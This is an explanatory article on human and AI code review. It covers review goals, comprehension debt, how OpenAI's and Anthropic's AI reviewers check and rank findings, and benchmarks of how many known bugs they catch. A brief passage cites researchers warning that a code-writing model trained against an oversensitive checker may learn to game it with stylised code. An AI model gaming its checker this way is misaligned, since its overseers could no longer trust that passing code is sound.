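# Combined human and AI code review, and whether teams still understand the code they ship

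## What is code review, and how does it spread knowledge of the code?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it is added. Most professional software teams do this. Until recently, both authors and reviewers were people. Now AI systems write a large share of new code, and other AI systems read and comment on it, so a change can go through the whole process without anyone understanding it. How much a team loses when that happens depends on what review did for the team, which was more than finding faults.

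### One change, from submission to merge

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects postcodes typed in lower case. An engineer adds a line that converts the postcode to capitals before the page checks it. The engineer also adds an automated test, a small program that enters a lower-case postcode and confirms that the page accepts it. The whole change is about a dozen lines.

Before adding those lines to the codebase, the shared code from which the team builds its releases, the engineer opens a *pull request*. This is a proposed set of changes, with a title and a short description of what the changes do and why. The engineer is the pull request's *author*, the person answerable for it, even if an AI wrote every line.

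Opening the pull request starts the automated tests, both the new one and the team's existing ones, and they all pass. A colleague, the *reviewer*, then opens the pull request in a web tool such as GitHub, which shows the lines added and removed. The reviewer remembers that the shop also looks up delivery prices using the postcode exactly as the customer typed it, which the tests do not cover. A customer who types in lower case would now get past the check and then find no delivery price. The reviewer explains this in a *comment* attached to the new line. The author moves the conversion to the point where the page first receives the postcode, adds a second test and uploads the new version. The tests run again, the reviewer reads the revision and gives *approval*, and the author *merges* the pull request, which means accepting it into the shared codebase.

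Real changes are often about this small. At Google, the median change was 24 lines, more than three quarters of changes had a single reviewer, and the median wait for full approval was under four hours, according to figures from 2018 collected in Duerschmid's textbook chapter *Modern Code Review*.

Code review used to be much slower and more formal. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a procedure called formal inspection, in which three to six developers sat in a conference room with printouts of the code. A moderator controlled the pace, a reader narrated the code line by line so that its author could hear how someone else interpreted it, and the others checked the logic against lists of known kinds of error. Inspections found many faults, but getting everyone into the room took time. *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (Rigby and Bird, 2013) compared inspections at the telecoms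 company Lucent in the 1990s with later reviews at Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker AMD. The median inspection at Lucent took ten days, while the median review on the later projects took between 15 and 21 hours, and the changes under review were far smaller. Teams had dropped the meeting, the fixed roles and the printouts, but a knowledgeable colleague still read the code before it was added to the shared codebase.

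### Coding agents, AI reviewers and how to score them

A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. If asked to make a program accept lower-case postcodes, it can search the codebase for the relevant files, edit them, run the tests, revise its edits if the tests fail, and open the pull request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. An *AI reviewer* is an AI system that reads a pull request and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. Some companies sell dedicated AI reviewers, but a coding agent can also review code. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani describes pointing Claude Code or Codex at a batch of incoming pull requests and asking which look safe to merge and which look risky.

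Precision and recall measure how well a reviewer, human or AI, finds problems. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's comments that point to real problems. *Recall* is the share of the real problems in a change that the reviewer finds.

Take a pull request with ten bugs in it. An AI reviewer leaves eight comments. Six of them point to six different bugs and the other two are false alarms. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. If its makers tune it to comment only when it is nearly certain, it might leave two comments, both correct, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. If they tune it the other way, it might leave thirty comments and find nine of the bugs. Recall is then 90%, but precision is 30%, and the author has to work through 21 false alarms to get the benefit. (Recall is the harder number to obtain, since it requires a count of the bugs that the reviewer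 missed. On live code nobody has that count.)

Neither number registers whether anybody learned anything.

### What teams wanted from review, and what they got

Learning has long been one of the reasons for code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studies reviewers at a large software company where pull requests are arriving faster than people can read them. It lists the goals of review as finding defects, improving the code, transferring knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership. In the postcode example, the missing delivery price is a defect. Renaming a confusing variable would be an improvement. Shared ownership means that if the checkout page breaks while the author is on holiday, someone else knows the code well enough to repair it. Knowledge transfer includes teaching junior engineers,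 who pick up the team's conventions from senior colleagues' comments and read those colleagues' changes to see how they solve problems.

The best-known evidence on how these purposes compare is Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched 17 Microsoft employees from 16 product teams carry out a review, and interviewed them. They sorted 570 review comments into categories by hand, then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The programmers ranked their reasons for reviewing as follows.

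| Reason for review | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 44% | 78% |
| Improving the code | 39% | 78% |
| Finding alternative solutions | 17% | 57% |
| Transferring knowledge | 8% | 38% |
| Team awareness | 9% | 38% |
| Shared ownership | 6% | about 27% |

(The first-place figures add up to more than 100%, evidently because some people put more than one reason first.)

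The comments did not match the ranking. Code improvements made up 29% of them. Defects made up 14%, the fourth most common of nine categories, and most of those comments concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a missed corner case. Six of the 570 comments raised a high-level defect. The second most common category was understanding, in which reviewers asked what a change was for and authors explained it.

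A count of comments is a crude measure of value, since one comment that stops a payment error may be worth more than fifty about variable names. The sample also came from a single company, though Duerschmid also reports a low share of defects, 14% to 25%, across studies of Microsoft, Google and open-source projects.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to the difficulty of understanding someone else's change. Programmers said finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of those surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. Reviewers who didn't know the files commented on formatting and obvious mistakes instead. So a team needs people who already know the code to find its serious faults, and review is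 one way people get to know it. If they stop learning the code, the team should also get worse at finding faults, after some delay.

It is harder to tell how much people learn from reviews. All but one of the 17 interviewees brought up learning without a prompt, and one senior developer said that a review which teaches the reviewer nothing about the area was not as good as it could have been. Yet reviewers pointed the author to something to learn from in only 12 of the 570 comments. Bacchelli and Bird concede that a reviewer can learn a great deal from a change without writing anything, so the comments can't show how much reviewers learn, and the only remaining evidence is what developers say about it.

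### Counting the files that engineers know

Rigby and Bird looked for evidence of that silent learning in the records of about 330,000 reviews from three Microsoft projects (the search engine Bing, Office and the database SQL Server) and two led by Google (Android and Chromium OS). For each developer, they counted the distinct files in the changes the developer had submitted, then added any other files in the changes the developer had reviewed. They left out changes that touched more than ten files, which would have inflated the totals.

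The median Chromium OS developer had submitted changes to 24 files and reviewed changes to 38. Together these came to 43 distinct files, 79% more than the developer had changed. The increase was 66% on Android, 100% on Bing, 122% on Office and 150% on SQL Server. Android's low figure partly reflects its many occasional contributors, as more than half of its developers had modified fewer than five files. Excluding people who had modified five or fewer, reviewing raised the median Android developer's total from 16 files to 25, still an increase of more than half.

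These are large effects, and they appear on every project for which Rigby and Bird had the data. But the files a developer was said to "know about" included any file in which the developer had reviewed even one change, and on the Microsoft projects an approval without a comment counted as a review. Someone who studied the change for an hour got the same credit as someone who glanced at it and clicked "approve". The figures are best taken as a measure of how much code people see through review. They don't measure how much people absorb, which depends on how they read.

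### How a reviewer comes to understand a change

*Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest look at how reviewers read code. The researchers observed ten reviewers, most of whom had a decade or more of experience or were recommended by colleagues, as they reviewed 25 real pull requests from their own queues. The reviewers thought aloud, and the researchers interviewed them after each review. The changes ranged from two lines to 34,520 (the largest because it included a huge machine-generated file). The researchers used about 15 hours of recordings to build a *code review comprehension model*, which extends Stanley Letovsky's 1987 account of how programmers understand code. In that account, a programmer combines what they already know with what is in front of them to build a *mental model*, an internal picture of what the code does and why.

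A reviewer starts with a mental model of the existing system. In the postcode example, that model includes the delivery-price lookup, although nothing in the dozen changed lines mentions delivery prices.

In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer then built up context before inspecting the code, mainly from the pull request's title and description, the entry in the team's issue tracker and any earlier discussion. In the other two, the reviewer already had the context. Reviewers use this context to form an expectation of what the code will do. One reviewer read the title of a change that added a counter for a certain kind of database load, guessed that the author would count the loads per request and log them, and later found that in the code. If the code matches the expectation, the reviewer only has to confirm it, while a mismatch shows the reviewer where something may be wrong.

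Reviewers then inspected the code. They mostly read small changes, up to about 176 changed lines in this sample, from top to bottom. For larger changes, they reviewed the easy files first, started at the core of the change and followed the data outward, or split the change into chunks and reviewed them one at a time. In four reviews they ran the code. As they read, they built a mental model of the proposed change with three layers. The *specification* is what the change should achieve, such as making the page accept lower-case postcodes. The *implementation* is what the code does, such as converting the text to capitals at a certain point. The third layer, which Letovsky called *annotation*, links the two, so that the reviewer can say which lines serve which goal and notice a goal that no line serves.

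Finally, the reviewer compares the change with their ideal solution. The ideal postcode fix converts the text once, on arrival, so that every later step receives the same form. The author's first version converts it too late, and the reviewer's comment describes this difference. Reviewers do not always insist on the ideal. One reviewer accepted a solution that they did not think was better, because it solved the problem and did no lasting harm to the code.

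Review also adds to the team's knowledge, because the reviewer learns about the system from each change and uses what they learned in the next review. A reviewer who has read the postcode fix closely knows where the conversion happens, and will spot a later change that bypasses it.

All of this depends on the reviewer reading the change, and even these reviewers sometimes did not. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found that some reviews aimed at a full understanding of the change, while others covered only certain aspects or files. Some reviews were shallow, with the reviewer forming a superficial idea of the change and basing the verdict on other things, such as passing tests or the expertise of the other reviewers. One team lead said that with a very big pull request they trust the automated tests to show that existing behaviour is unaffected. In the postcode example, the tests passed on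 the first version, so a reviewer who relied on them would have approved it, missed the bug, and learned little about the change beyond its title.

Shallow reading can be sensible. A one-line change may need no more, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague is going through the hard part can reasonably leave it to them. The team then still understands the change, even though one reviewer does not. The study also did not test what reviewers remembered afterwards, so the link between close reading and lasting knowledge is an inference from the model. The inference seems safe, because reviewers cannot remember details they never took in. If respected reviewers skim while being observed, ordinary reviewers presumably skim at least as often. One of the observed reviewers said that being watched had probably made them more thorough than usual.

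### Comprehension debt, technical debt and intent debt

An engineer who writes code by hand comes to understand at least part of it, and a reviewer who reads it closely becomes the second person to do so. If a coding agent writes the code, the engineer may accept it without understanding it. If an AI also reviews it, there may be no one who understands the change. Newman and colleagues summarise earlier studies of non-academic writing on the subject, which include knowledge transfer among the things AI may affect in review.

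*Comprehension debt*, which some writers call *cognitive debt*, is the gap between the code a team has shipped and the code its members understand. The term is based on *technical debt*, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in the early 1990s for the extra work that hastily written code causes later. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, discusses technical and cognitive debt alongside *intent debt*, the absence of any record of the goals, constraints and reasons behind the code.

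The postcode fix can illustrate all three kinds of debt. If the author had pasted the conversion into three files, anyone changing it later would have to find and edit every copy. That is technical debt, and it is in the code, where a tool can detect it and an engineer or an agent can clean it up. If the shop needs capitals because its courier's system rejects anything else, and nobody wrote this down, that is intent debt. Once the people who made the decision have left, the reason may be impossible to recover. Comprehension debt is a gap in the team's knowledge. The team has it if the code is tidy and the reason is on file, but no one on the team knows that delivery prices depend on the conversion.

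Each kind of debt can produce the others. Engineers who do not understand a system make poor changes to it, which adds technical debt, and messy code is in turn harder to understand. Without a record of intent, newcomers struggle to form an accurate picture of the system. But teams notice some kinds much more easily than others. They notice technical debt through slow builds and modules that everyone dreads touching. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, argues that comprehension debt instead creates false confidence, because the code looks clean and the tests pass.

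Storey's first post on cognitive debt, *Cognitive Debt* (2026), gives an example from an entrepreneurship course. Seven or eight weeks in, one student team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey met with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together. This is only one team of students, and their code may well have been messy too. Osmani's essay retells the same story, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

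The idea is older than either term. In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program includes not only its source code but also a theory, held in its developers' minds, of what the program does and how they can change it. The term "comprehension debt" was in use by autumn 2025. *The real problem with AI coding* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2025) credits it to Jason Gorman of the training company Codemanship, and *Comprehension Debt* (jduncan, 2025) quotes Gorman's definition that the debt arises when teams produce code faster than they can understand it. Osmani defined it in March 2026 as the growing gap between how much code exists in a system and how much of it any human genuinely understands.

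In February 2026, Storey described "cognitive debt" as a term already gaining traction. Storey applied it to teams, and notes that Kosmyna and colleagues had used it for reduced brain engagement in individuals working with AI. A follow-up post, *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (2026), defines it as the accumulated gap between a system's evolving structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works. The term "intent debt" comes from Storey's March 2026 model.

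The meaning of "comprehension debt" has not settled since then. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' writing, uses the term for one developer's gap in understanding and treats the team's gap as a separate theme. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reserves it for cases where a team knows it cannot explain its working code but puts off understanding it. Osmani holds nearly the opposite, that the debt usually builds up without anyone deciding to let it. Both surely happen, and the difference matters in practice because a team that knows which code it does not understand can at least plan to go back to it.

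A more important disagreement is over how much understanding is enough. Under Osmani's definition, every line that nobody understands adds to the debt, even if no one will ever need to touch it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a definition that measures the gap against the understanding a team needs for its current and future work. This fits better with how teams have always worked. Storey points out that no single developer has ever needed to understand a whole system, as long as enough people together understand enough to change it safely. But future needs are hard to predict, and an unexpected failure can make a forgotten file critical.

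Some engineers blame the loss of knowledge on teams neglecting their craft rather than on AI. They argue that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and thorough testing prevent it. Storey agrees in principle but replies that the incentives have changed. When code takes little effort to produce, even a disciplined team has to deliberately slow down for its understanding to keep up.

The amount of AI a team uses is a poor guide to how much comprehension debt it carries. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) makes this point about students, but it applies equally to professionals. Someone who delegates most of the writing but checks, explains and maintains the result may carry little debt, while a single critical component that nobody can explain may create a lot. In a diary studied for *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), a student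 reported that the AI's code worked well until it needed changing, and that they then struggled to understand even its simplest syntax.

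## How do AI reviewers work, and where do they sit beside human reviewers?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of the AI reviewers their own engineers use. OpenAI's is part of Codex, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained it. Anthropic launched its reviewer, Code Review, in March 2026, and the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes it as a team of agents that examines each pull request. Both companies sell these reviewers, so their claims about quality need some care and are less useful than their descriptions of how the reviewers work.

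### What the AI reviewer has to work with

The simplest design gives a language model the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code, and asks it to list problems. Most earlier attempts worked this way, according to Trębacz and colleagues. It is the fastest method, but the model cannot see how the change affects the rest of the system. Given only the dozen lines of the postcode fix, a model could confirm that the conversion to capitals works, but it could at best guess that the delivery-price lookup exists.

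The alternative is to give the model the whole codebase, tools for searching it, and permission to run code. The model can then look up every place where the shop uses a postcode, find the delivery-price lookup, and run the checkout with a lower-case postcode to see what happens.

OpenAI compared the two designs by having experienced software engineers judge the comments its models made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Given the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. Instructions alone can't improve both precision and recall, because telling a model to report more or fewer problems only trades one for the other.

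An AI reviewer sometimes needs to see more than one repository to find a bug. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change from March 2026 that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour idle. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as the tests. Afterwards, Anthropic's engineers ran Code Review on the faulty pull requests again, with the other repositories it needed for full context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, and the engineers already knew which repositories mattered, which they would not know for an ordinary pull request. Anthropic has since worked on letting Code Review use additional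 repositories.

Reviewers need some information that is not in the code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a one-line tidy-up that changes the end of a notification's name from "completed" to "done". The program still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. An experienced colleague might remember this. OpenAI lets teams record such knowledge as rules in a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex consults when it reviews a change and can cite in its comments. In OpenAI's tests, Codex with the rules made 98% of the comments they required, compared with 58.3% for a baseline version. This result shows that Codex applies written rules, but reveals little about how well it finds bugs that no rule covers.

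Anthropic's reviewer has an equivalent file, REVIEW.md, whose contents go into every reviewing agent's instructions. Files like these also reduce intent debt, because writing a rule means recording what has to stay the same and, preferably, why.

### Searching in parallel, then testing each finding

Anthropic's Code Review has several agents examine a pull request at the same time. Each looks for a different class of problem, such as logic errors, security holes or mishandled unusual inputs, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Code Review*. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, told Addy Osmani that there are five to ten agents, in a conversation summarised by O'Reilly. Large or complex changes get more agents and a deeper reading. In the postcode case, one agent might trace the postcode through the shop's systems while another tests whether a malicious customer could enter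 something harmful in the box.

Several searchers should find more bugs than one, but they will also raise more false alarms and sometimes report the same bug twice. So a separate step tests each candidate against how the code actually behaves. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes the deeper version that engineers can start themselves, in which the system independently reproduces every finding before reporting it. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), summarises the internal process of Anthropic's Claude Code team: agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only the findings that survive. For the postcode bug, a checking agent could submit an order with a lower-case postcode. If a delivery price appears, the finding was wrong and the author never sees it.

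This approach depends on checking code taking less computation than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that it does, because writing a correct change can require a broad search through possible solutions, while a single failing case is enough to show that a change is wrong. They varied how much computation OpenAI's reviewer could use and measured how many known problems it found. Using a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems, although it did less well on code that Codex had written. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. The test counted only problems that people had already confirmed, so it can't show whether the new findings of a reviewer with more computation are right.

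After the check, Anthropic's system merges duplicates and ranks what is left. It labels a finding "Important" if the author should fix it before merging, "Nit" if it is minor, and "Pre-existing" if the bug was in the codebase before this change. Each finding appears as a comment on the relevant line, with an expandable explanation of why Claude flagged it and how it verified the problem. At launch, the average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. Codex posts less, since on GitHub it raises only problems in its two highest priority classes, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*.

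OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices about precision and recall. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. Wu's team at Anthropic plotted the number of bugs found against the number of agents and the thoroughness of the review, and picked a setting with very high recall. Wu reasoned that a team that wants to rely on AI review probably wants the most comprehensive review available. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic also filters its findings heavily before anyone reads them. The main downsides of its extra recall are higher computing costs and longer waits.

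### When is a comment worth posting?

OpenAI has written down the trade-off that its reviewer should make. A comment is worth posting if this sum comes out positive, and the higher the better:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) that it is wrong. The cost saved is what the problem would have cost if it had reached users. Someone has to check the comment whether or not it is right, so the checking cost always applies in full.

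Suppose the reviewer suspects a serious bug and is 80% likely to be right. (All the numbers here are invented.) Catching the bug now would save 60 minutes of work, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth

(0.8 × 60) − 5 − (0.2 × 10) = 48 − 5 − 2 = +41 minutes.

Now take a remark about style that is 90% likely to be right but would save only 2 minutes, with the same costs for checking and false alarms:

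(0.9 × 2) − 5 − (0.1 × 10) = 1.8 − 5 − 1 = −4.2 minutes.

The reviewer should post the bug and leave out the style remark, even though the style remark is more likely to be correct. The style remark saves 2 minutes but takes 5 to check, so it loses 3 minutes even if it is always right. With these figures, the bug is worth posting if the probability that it is real is above 15/70, or about 21%.

So the rule alone does not require high precision. A reviewer could follow it and be wrong most of the time, if missed bugs did a lot of harm and false alarms did little. OpenAI prefers precision because it thinks false alarms do a lot of harm. Developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then catches nothing. If a false alarm counts as 60 lost minutes instead of 10, to allow for lost trust, the same bug has to be about 54% likely before it is worth raising.

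It is also easy to underestimate how long checking takes. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalls thinking that some of Codex's comments were wrong until an hour of digging showed that they were right. If checking takes an hour, the serious bug above scores −14 instead of +41. Trębacz adds that even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge comments found it very hard when the code was not their own. AI comments therefore seem likely to take more work to check in a team with a lot of comprehension debt, because more of its code is, in effect, somebody else's.

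The formula also counts the time a person spends checking a comment only as a negative. An engineer who spends an hour investigating a comment usually understands that part of the code better afterward, but the formula leaves out that benefit. This is reasonable for a tool meant to save time, but tuning an AI reviewer to the formula pushes it to require as little reading from people as possible.

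OpenAI uses different settings when it trains a model to write code. The automated checks that score the model's attempts favour recall, which means catching more errors even if that raises more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm in training because no person has to read every objection, but a missed error could reward the model for faulty code. The checks can also use extra information about what the task requires, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the author wanted from an incomplete description.

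Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker used both to train a code-writing model and to review pull requests could fail at both. If the checker is oversensitive, the model may learn to satisfy it by writing overly cautious or stylised code, and people would stop listening to its comments on their pull requests. OpenAI therefore trains the deployed reviewer as a separate task, although the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model.

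### What the acceptance figures show

By October 2025, OpenAI's AI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of the reactions people left on its comments were positive.

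A code change after a comment suggests that the developer found the comment worth acting on, but doesn't establish that it was correct. Developers may make a harmless edit because that is quicker than arguing, or ignore an accurate comment because the problem is trivial or can wait. The reviewer's true precision could be higher or lower than 46%, and its recall remains unknown.

The gap between 46% and 53% has several possible explanations. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code. Authors may find it harder to judge a comment on code they did not write, or care less about it. People may also give Codex different kinds of tasks from the ones they do themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that the two groups of pull requests may differ, but concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The figures are compatible with that conclusion but only weakly support it.

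They are even weaker evidence of understanding, because the author may not have made the change. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex often helps make these changes, and on GitHub a one-line request gets Codex to fix a problem it has just reported. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, on Anthropic's developer blog, Osmani (2026) writes that an agent commonly does this follow-up work on the Claude Code team. The agent may already have updated the pull request in response to a reviewer's finding by the time the author returns.

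If the postcode fix went through such a process, the AI reviewer would spot the missing delivery price and a coding agent would move the conversion to the right place. The final code would be the same as when a colleague left the comment and the author dealt with it, and the statistics would record a successful comment. But the colleague and the author both ended up knowing that delivery prices depend on the postcode's format, and with the AI reviewer and coding agent it's possible that nobody would.

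Anthropic's best-known figure has a different weakness, which is that it appears to include Claude's own comments. Before the company introduced Code Review internally, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and by March 2026 the share was 54%. Output per engineer had tripled over the previous year, so human reviewers may well have been commenting less than they once did. They could have commented even less after Code Review arrived, and the share would have risen anyway. The increase shows that more pull requests now get comments, but not that people read more of them.

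Anthropic also reports how often Code Review finds something.

| Size of pull request | Share with findings | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 changed lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 changed lines | 84% | 7.5 |

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the rest include findings they ignored as well as ones they confirmed. Trębacz sometimes needed a long time to decide whether a comment was right, so many false findings could go unmarked.

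The individual cases are more persuasive. In one, an engineer at Anthropic changed a single line in a live service, a kind of change that usually gets quick approval. Code Review flagged it as critical because it would have stopped the service from authenticating anyone. The engineer fixed it before merging and said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. In another, at the storage project TrueNAS, Code Review found an old bug next to the code under review that was silently wiping a store of encryption keys. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show what Code Review can catch but not how often it catches such problems.

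### Four ways to combine AI and human review

What a team learns from reviews depends more on what people still read than on how good the AI reviewer is. Teams commonly combine AI and human reviewers in four ways, and many use more than one.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| The author runs the AI before submitting | Reviews the change before any colleague sees it | The author reads the findings, and a colleague then reviews the corrected change |
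| The AI comments alongside a human reviewer | Posts findings on the pull request | The reviewer reads the change, and the author reads comments from both |
| The reviewer uses the AI to explain the change | Summarises, answers questions, sorts the queue | The reviewer reads the explanation and as much of the code as they choose |
| The AI reviews and a human only approves | Reviews the change and sometimes fixes it | The approver reads the AI's verdict and the test results |

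Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a command that lets authors run a review on their own machine, and many OpenAI engineers use theirs before they upload a change. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, argues that AI review belongs at this stage, because comments made once the pull request is open arrive after the author has moved on to something else. Once an author and their agents have checked a change properly, Bakker sees little point in colleagues looking for bugs in it. In return, Bakker expects the author to understand the change and its risks, including any altered behaviour, though not to know every line an agent wrote. This makes one person responsible for most of the understanding, and that person can easily skip it, because Anthropic's command has an option that applies the AI's suggestions straight away.

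In the second arrangement, the AI comments on the pull request and a human reviewer still has to approve it, so in principle the AI's review is added to the human's rather than replacing it. Both products worked this way at launch. Anthropic's Code Review doesn't approve or block anything by default, and in July 2026 Srikanth still described Codex as "an additional reviewer", with tests and required approvals as the actual barriers.

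Human reviewers may change how they review when an AI also reviews the code. Wu says that for most pull requests at Anthropic, the human reviewer skims for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumes that the AI has checked that the code works. *Level Up!*, the study of reviewers at a large software company, found a similar shift towards high-level concerns such as design and intent. There is a good case for this division of labour, since people's time is scarce and the AI reads every line. But the delivery-price bug came from how two pieces of code interact, and a reviewer who assumes that the code works has less reason to learn about such interactions. Trębacz has also seen people at OpenAI starting to rely on the AI's thumbs-up as verification.

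In a variant described in Tag1's *Human in the Middle*, the AI drafts a complete review that only the human reviewer can see. The reviewer decides, line by line, what to publish under their own name. They therefore have to judge each comment before the author sees it, whereas they could leave ordinary AI comments for the author to judge. They may still focus mainly on the code the AI flagged.

Reviewers can also use AI to sort the queue, as Osmani does, or to make sense of a single change. An explanation would help them build context, which came first in nearly all of the reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed. A good one could let a reviewer get to the difficult part sooner. But Bakker complains that agent-written descriptions, though complete, are so long that even learning what a pull request is about takes time. A wrong explanation is worse than none, because the reviewer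 then reads the code with the wrong expectation. If the agent that wrote the code also wrote the explanation, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

To guard against this, Wu advises junior engineers to ask Claude Code their basic questions about the codebase and take the answers to a senior engineer, who can correct them. Wu also advises them to add whatever was missing to the instruction file that Claude reads. This is slower than accepting the answers, but both engineers end up better informed and the file becomes more complete.

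In the last arrangement, a person approves the change without reviewing it. Tools increasingly make this easy. In March 2026, Anthropic said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". By November, Code Review was generally available with three levels of thoroughness, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced two more agents in beta. PR Steward responds to review comments and repairs failing tests, and Claude Approvals can approve routine changes itself if the team's written policy allows it. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, the policy can require a person for sensitive code, set how many people must approve, and specify whether the author counts as one of them. A team can first run Claude Approvals in an observation mode, where it posts its decisions without approving anything. The team can then compare those decisions with its human reviewers'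 decisions.

It is hard to say how many teams have gone this far. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Some of these organisations may also have a person read the changes, so the share of teams whose people only approve is presumably smaller.

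Anthropic's Claude Code team is deliberately moving in this direction. Wang (2026) says in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team now looks for the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or reverts (merged changes that the team later undoes). Claude writes roughly 90% of the team's code, and InfoQ reports in *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) that the team claims nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Wu, however, says Anthropic's engineers still have to understand every line an agent creates for them, so that they can respond quickly when something breaks. Both can be true, because each engineer could understand their own changes without anyone understanding the whole codebase. The team's understanding would then depend almost entirely on authors reading what their agents produce, and a team that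 tracks only incidents and reverts may not notice if the authors stop reading it.

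## What do AI reviewers miss?

When a human reviewer skims a pull request because an AI has already checked it, they depend on the AI's recall, the share of bugs it catches. Nobody can measure recall on live code, so researchers take bugs that people eventually found, trace each one to the pull request that introduced it, and have an AI review that pull request as if it were new.

### How many known bugs do AI reviewers find?

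*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) introduces CRBugBench, the broadest test of this kind, built from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer spotted the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug got past review and someone reported it later. The AI receives the repository as it stood at the time, with the pull request's title and description, but is not told that there is a bug. It ranks its findings by severity, and it scores a hit if at least two of three language-model judges match one of its top five findings to the known bug.

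*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a test built from 265 security flaws in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. An AI reviewer scores a hit only if it explains the root cause, so pointing at the right line for the wrong reason counts as a miss. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is more lenient. It counts any comment that identifies the known defect or directly relates to it, and averages the verdicts of three judging models. Its scores come from 174 bugs in open-source Python projects.

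| Test and publication date | Known problems | AI reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench, October 2026 | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% |
| CRBugBench, October 2026 | Bugs that got past review | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| SecPRBench, October 2026 | Security flaws that got past review | Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| SecPRBench, October 2026 | Security flaws that got past review | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
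| CR-Bench-v2, November 2026 | Bugs that got past review | GPT-5-mini | 33.7% |
| CR-Bench-v2, November 2026 | Bugs that got past review | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |

AI reviewers did much worse on CR-Bench-v2, probably because it tested older models. On CRBugBench, GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the bugs that had got past review, almost exactly its score on CR-Bench-v2. Newer models do far better. Across both halves of CRBugBench, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) found 47.7% of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) found 71.9%.

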